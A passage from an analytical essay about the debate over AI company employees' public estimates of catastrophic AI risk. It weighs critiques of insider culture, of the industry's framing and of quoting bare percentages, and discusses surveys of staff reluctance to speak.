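Reuters reported later in September that Anthropic planned to warn potential investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in disclosures to investors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of either hype or sincere belief.

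These replies do not rule out a milder form of the marketing explanation. Staff may sincerely believe their estimates, while their employer tolerates the publicity because it does little harm to sales. An aircraft manufacturer would quickly lose customers if its chief safety engineer gave a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Where such warnings don't hurt sales, sincere pessimists can speak more freely and the public will hear more from them, so commercial interest affects who gets heard without changing what anyone believes.

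### Whether company culture distorts judgement

Lambert accepts that Coxon is sincere but doubts the judgement of people who work at the leading companies, especially Anthropic. He writes that they work with "religious energy", and that an environment where this is normal "will inevitably distort any human's understanding of technical progress". He thinks the probability of complete extinction is so low that it isn't worth discussing, but he takes other dangers seriously, such as AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure.

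Staff who fear extinction generally expect AI to improve itself at an accelerating rate until nobody can monitor it. Lambert also doubts their technical reasoning, because he thinks they overlook how much depends on people, who still have to build the models and allocate a company's resources. He expects AI to remain far better at some kinds of research than others, so he expects smaller gains from self-improvement than they do.

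He thinks they are overconfident because they have been right before. Many of them bet on AI's progress when few others did, and he admits that they forecast it better than he could have. But people who correctly predicted that AI would become capable may still be wrong about what it will do next, and the results of the persuasion tournament support this caution.

If Lambert is right about the culture, an anonymous survey of Anthropic's staff would find the same high estimates they give in public. His account is closer to an informational cascade, or to the belief signalling Funkhouser describes, than to preference falsification.

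His evidence for it is thin, however. He relies on his own interactions and on "a common agreement" among friends who work elsewhere. That is one social circle's opinion of another, and his friends could have reinforced one another's scepticism in the same way. VandeHei and Allen argue the opposite, that it would be reckless to ignore people who have seen models the public has not. Insiders may well have better information but worse perspective. To separate the two, someone would need to compare people's estimates before they joined a company with their estimates a year or two later, and with those of similar people who turned down an offer.

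In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport also found the attitude in current employees' replies more disturbing than the resignation, noting that former employees had made such claims before.

### Whether the industry imposed the story

The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has imposed the story of extinction by AI on everyone else. In his view, technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men who create things beyond ordinary comprehension. Journalists and politicians have few ways to question such people, so when Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only gasp. Ball thinks critics should challenge the framing rather than argue over the percentage.

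Ball's best point is that knowing how to train a model is a different skill from predicting how governments, companies and billions of people will respond to it. Most coverage assumed that the people who build AI must know best whether it will kill us. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

The history he gives fits his theory less well. To show that the fear is old, he cites a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the warnings of the physicist Stephen Hawking, and the book by Soares and Yudkowsky. None of these people ran an AI company, and Soares and Yudkowsky want to stop the industry. The companies got the idea largely from outside, though they may since have found it useful.

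Some of the best-known people in AI, including Yann LeCun and the head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang, have publicly rejected such estimates. If the industry set out to impose one story, its own leading figures have not agreed on it.

### The authority of a percentage

Other critics objected mainly to the number. Jake Gold, an engineer who builds computing infrastructure for AI, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that a probability implies expertise and evidence, and that when Hubinger says "10 per cent", most people assume he has calculated it. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Gold objects that there are no past cases to learn from, whereas epidemiologists forecasting Covid could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology. He adds that Hubinger left college only in 2019, and that neither Hubinger nor Coxon has ten years of professional experience. Gold would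 like AI staff to explain how things could go wrong without inventing a number.

Their age is the weaker part of the complaint, because Hinton has decades of experience and also thinks 10 per cent is reasonable. He does concede Gold's point about evidence by calling such numbers guesses.

Harford asks whether the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates is a good way to begin a serious conversation. He worries that it distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. He also doubts that an accurate number would help much. His example is a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want, but never asked what form it would take. Even with a perfect forecast, the company would have missed the arrival of laptops and games consoles. Similarly, someone could know the exact probability of an AI catastrophe without knowing what to guard against.

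The case for giving a number anyway is that the alternative is often vaguer and no more modest. Marks wrote that AI "could cause human extinction", which someone could honestly say whether they put the probability at 0.1 per cent or 90 per cent. Readers then guess the figure, probably from how frightened the speaker sounds. A figure such as "more than 10 per cent" at least lets them see that Hubinger and Lambert disagree, and roughly by how much. Wolfe took a third approach, saying he had no figure for extinction and then describing what worried him.

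An estimate is useful only when it is quoted with its definition, which people often leave out. Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which the median researcher gave 10 per cent when asked about humanity losing control of AI. A reader who saw the two similar figures side by side would think that Hubinger was voicing the consensus of his field. His claim is far more extreme, because he meant that everyone would be dead within ten years, while the survey question set no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive.

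### Later polls and the cost of speaking

Surveys published after the wave don't settle whether staff had been hiding higher estimates. In October the Movchan Agency reported that 82 per cent of AI workers had kept quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky, and that 54 per cent had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent said they feared losing shares (Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*).

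These figures are weaker evidence of reputational pressure than they sound, because the question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy. Someone who thought a product demonstration exaggerated what a model could do, and said nothing, would count among the 82 per cent. Nearly a quarter of respondents said that their company overstated its AI's abilities, so some of those who stayed silent may doubt that AI is as powerful as their employers claim. Such doubts would go with a lower p(doom), not a higher one.

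The results Mousicos reports include no estimates of catastrophe and combine AI workers into one group, so they can't show what staff at Anthropic or OpenAI privately believe. The most direct evidence would be anonymous estimates from the same staff in August and October.

Some of those who spoke did suffer for it. Coxon lost his unvested shares and said he had "no idea" what he would do next. Hostile commentators attacked his personal life and the details of his account on X, according to Lambert. Zeteo mocked even the staff who agreed with him, asking Hubinger whether it wasn't his job to produce the missing plan.

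Company leaders, on the other hand, moved closer to the views of the people who had spoken out. Amodei published an essay that month calling on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman quickly agreed. Altman and Musk also accepted Amodei's proposal to place independent watchdogs inside AI companies. An employee who saw this had less reason to expect punishment for giving a public warning.

A company can also discourage people without punishing them. In the Palisade videos, staff said that AI companies celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution (The Jerusalem Post). An ambitious researcher could learn from this which opinions help a career.
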